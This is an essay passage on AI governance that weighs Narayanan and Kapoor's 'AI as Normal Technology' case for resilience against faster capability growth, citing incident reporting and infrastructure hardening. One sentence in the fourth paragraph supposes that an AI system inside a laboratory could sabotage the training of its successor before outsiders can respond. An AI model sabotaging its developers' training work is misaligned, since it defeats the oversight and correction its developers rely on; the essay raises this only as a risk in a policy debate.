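The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power in the world, and expect that power to grow slowly, because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology and can decide how much control to give it. On their view, most protection should come where AI is used, from the same kinds of safeguards that already limit what people and companies can do.

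Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI, because such rules are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and they concentrate AI in a few organisations, so that one failure could do great damage. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks whose timing and form no one can predict. They recommend reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. These measures are useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives resilience a similar role, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

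Resilience has a large practical advantage if the threshold comes late. It needs no trigger, so a missed signal can't delay it and a false alarm can't discredit it. Governments should do much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend even if they reject the idea that AI is a normal technology.

But resilience takes time too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and that the main difficulty now is fixing them fast enough. If AI improved several times faster, attackers could find flaws faster, while hospitals and power companies would still have to test and install each repair. Resilience also offers less protection if the danger arises inside a laboratory, where an AI system could sabotage the training of its successor before anyone outside can defend against it.

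Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest if AI takes years to gain power after it becomes capable. A threshold inside AI research wouldn't by itself prove them wrong, since rapid progress in a laboratory could still spread slowly through the economy. But their case for relying mainly on resilience would weaken if AI companies kept giving AI more control over their own research, which they can do without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.
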